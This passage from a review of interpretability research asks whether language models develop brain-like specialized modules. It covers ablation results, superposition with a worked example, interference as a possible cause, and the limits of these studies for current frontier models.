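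A follow-up by Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, had more discouraging results. It tested 16 models with 3 to 90 billion weights. Silencing the units that responded most to social or mathematical problems did no more damage than silencing random ones. Silencing the units selected with the mathematics test even impaired performance on social problems more than silencing those selected with the social test. The tests may partly explain these results, because the social one compared just ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs, and the mathematical one used only addition and subtraction.

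### Why the methods disagree

The studies looked for specialization in different places:

| Study | Units | How the researchers chose them | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han, Andreas and colleagues | Feed-forward neurons | Largest estimated effect on the answer | 0.1% |
| Hanna and colleagues | Connections between heads and layers | Enough of them to keep 85% of performance | 0.7–3.0% |
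| AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues | Entries in the residual stream | Largest difference in activity | Up to 1% |

The size of the sets could explain much of the disagreement. A circuit that has to preserve 85% of performance needs many minor connections, which are more likely to serve several tasks. In the larger models, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap between them fell to 1.4 when the sets included 5% of neurons. Hanna and colleagues found almost the same ratio, 0.15 to 0.11. Their units were different, so the match may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that the two studies describe the same kind of system at different levels of detail.

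The type of unit tested probably matters as well. The residual stream has rotational symmetry, so gradient descent has little tendency to give each of its entries a separate function. Feed-forward neurons have much less of this symmetry. Tests that silence single entries of the residual stream could therefore miss a real division of function. Tests of single units missed such a division in the recurrent networks of Saha and colleagues, where only combinations of units separated the tasks. The single "neurons" that Hanna and colleagues examined were entries in each component's output to the residual stream. Jamaa and colleagues suspect that examining only the output of each layer was too coarse.

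If this is right, the language test's success on the same kind of unit needs explaining. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the test may have found "outlier" units, whose activity can be 20 times that of their neighbours. Setting such a unit to zero can break a model for reasons unrelated to language. The test compares the difference in a unit's activity with how much that activity varies, so it does not favour large values as such, but an outlier could still pass. The nonsense produced after the units were set to zero also looks more like a general breakdown than like the speech of a patient whose other abilities are intact.

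The studies also used different tasks. Six of the eight language tasks that Han, Andreas and colleagues used depend on number or gender, and three of them test whether words like "this" and "these" agree with the noun that follows. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that language models handle different kinds of agreement with the same units. The overlap within the language domain may therefore come largely from a mechanism for agreement. Hanna and colleagues used more varied formal tasks, which makes a unified language module harder to find but would make it more convincing if found.

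Model size is also a possible explanation, because their models were several times smaller. However, the separation did not grow steadily with size among the six larger models. The ratio was 3.5 at both 24 and 70 billion weights, and it peaked at 5.9 in one of the two models with 32 billion.

### Interference and superposition

Han, Andreas and colleagues propose that networks without the brain's constraints specialize because computations that a model needs at the same time can interfere with one another. Someone predicting the last pages of a detective novel may have to work out a motive, rule out suspects by logic and judge whether a bullet could have passed through a window, while also following the grammar. If the same neurons carried all of this information, the signals could corrupt one another. Shared neurons also cause problems during learning, because an update that improves one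 ability can damage another.

Shuffled training reduces the second problem but not the first, so interference while the model is running seems to better explain specialization in language models.

A model also has far more to represent than it has neurons, which is a strong reason to share them. In the resulting arrangement, called superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) mentions superposition as the source of neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

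A small example shows when superposition works. Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to store three features, and represents them as

a = (1, 0), b = (−1/2, √3/2), c = (−1/2, −√3/2)

These are three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network multiplies the stored numbers by that feature's arrow and sets any negative result to zero. If only a is present, the readings are 1 for a and −1/2 for b and c, which become 0, so the network recovers all three values correctly. If a and b are both present, the stored sum is (1/2, √3/2), and the readings for a and b are 1/2 each, half their correct values.

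Superposition therefore causes little interference between features that rarely occur together, and more between those that often do. If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, any two will occur together in about one of every 10,000 cases. On this account, a network should keep features separate if it needs them at the same time and let the others overlap. The theory of energy-efficient codes can predict the opposite, that functions used at different times will have separate neurons, so experiments could in principle distinguish the two explanations.

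Results from language models loosely fit the interference account. A model needs grammar alongside every other ability, so the account predicts that language neurons should be separate, and they do overlap least with those used for other abilities. Arithmetic tasks share many neurons, which also fits, since a model seldom needs to add and multiply in the same step. But tasks of the same kind could also share neurons simply because they have steps in common, and nobody seems to have tested whether the abilities that occur together most often in the training text also separate most.

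The image networks also fit this explanation. Faces and objects needed different features, so sharing features would have hurt performance, whereas food and cars could apparently rely more on features already used for objects. Every network faces pressure both to share features and to separate them, so we should expect partial specialization, in which the units that matter most for an ability are fairly distinct and many other units are shared across abilities.

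### From trained networks to a general principle

Han, Andreas and colleagues suggest that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems, because brains and language models arrived at a similar division of labour through very different processes. Their reasoning resembles an argument from evolution. Bats and dolphins developed echolocation separately, which is good evidence that it is useful and not a historical accident.

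Language models learned from text written by people with modular brains, so they did not develop independently of brains, which weakens the analogy. If arithmetic, gossip and descriptions of falling objects are separate in human writing because human brains process them separately, a model could learn the division from the text. The match between the model and the brain would then be closer to copying than to independent development.

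This objection is hard to settle with language models alone. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) used prompting or extra training to steer models towards one of six kinds of content, such as social or numerical. A model steered towards social content became relatively better at predicting activity in the brain regions for social thought, and the same pattern generally held for the other kinds. The match was better than chance in all 18 combinations of model, method and data set, and significantly so in 12. Text-trained models have therefore learned distinctions that correspond to brain systems, but they could have learned them either from the way people write or because predicting text well requires them.

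The image networks are better evidence against the objection. A photograph reflects much less of its maker's mental organization than a paragraph does, and one of the networks specialized without any human labels. The recurrent networks trained on 20 simple tasks used no human data. So specialization in general does not seem to require training data produced by modular brains. The finding that models divide along the same four lines as human brains is harder to defend against this objection.

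For predictions about today's frontier models, however, it hardly matters which explanation is right, because these models also learn from human text and should inherit whatever divisions it contains. The objection would matter for systems that learn mostly from simulations or from their own trial and error.

The four lines are also somewhat suspect, because the researchers chose tasks to represent four human categories and then looked for four clusters. They acknowledge that many of the tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so assigning them to brain networks involves some guesswork. Other groupings could work too, since the top neurons that Zhou and colleagues found in mixture-of-experts models also grouped by subject, such as medicine, and by question format.

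Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five models rate things as different as the grammar of a sentence, the quality of an answer and the sentiment of a restaurant review. They found that the tasks shared a set of attention heads and feed-forward layers across the four domains. This shared part seems to compute a general judgement, which later parts turn into a number or a word. Setting it to zero destroyed the models' ability to judge.

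The effect on other abilities varied widely. In Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on a set of clinical questions fell only from 88% to 85%, compared with 63% when the researchers silenced the same number of random parts of the same type. In the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, it fell severely, from 78% to 48%, though random silencing lowered it further, to 20%. In Gemma-3-12B, it fell from 79% to 18%, far below the 56% after random silencing, so judging and knowledge evidently relied on some of the same parts. Two models can thus do similar work with quite different degrees of separation between abilities, and a part that is fairly safe to remove from one might be essential in another.

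### Selective neurons and isolated modules

Many psychologists reserve "module" for an encapsulated part, one that works without drawing on information held elsewhere. Encapsulation is a stricter requirement than specialization, and the language model experiments do not test for it. All the feed-forward neurons in a layer read the same residual stream, so a neuron that matters only for social reasoning may still depend on what the language and physics neurons have written there.

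Ablation alone can't settle the matter. Béna and Goodman point out that studies that damage one part at a time can mislead researchers about what each part does, even when they find a double dissociation. For example, if either of two routes can support an ability, silencing one may have no effect, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that the route is irrelevant.

Specialized parts also show little sign of having separate wiring. For each pair of attention heads, Li and colleagues measured how strongly the weights allow the earlier head to influence the later one, and how closely their activity rises and falls together. The correlation between these two measures was only 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B and about zero in two smaller models, although it was higher in some layers. Heads that work together are therefore hard to find from the weights alone.

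Activity was more informative. In GPT-2, groups of heads with correlated activity partly matched the roles earlier researchers had identified in a well-known circuit. The match scored about 0.4, compared with 0.05 in a copy with random weights. The study leaves out feed-forward neurons, where the clearest specialization has appeared, but its results fit the view that transformers can have specialization without much structural modularity.

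### Distance from the frontier

The six models in the largest study date from July 2024 to March 2025 and are well behind the frontier of late 2026. They are also ordinary transformers, whereas many of the best current models are mixtures of experts, in which specialization depends partly on the router and on how developers balance the load. The study's tasks were easy by current standards, yet only one of the six models passed the test that involved multiplying and dividing three numbers written as words.

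The format of the tasks may matter more than the age of the models. Each problem required an immediate answer, and the researchers examined the neurons at a single token. A current model usually writes out its reasoning at length before it answers a hard question, and can set up an equation at one token and consider somebody's motives a hundred tokens later. Spreading the work over time would reduce the number of computations a model has to do at once. If interference is the main cause of specialization, such models might need it less than the older ones did, although they still have to combine grammar with everything else at every token.
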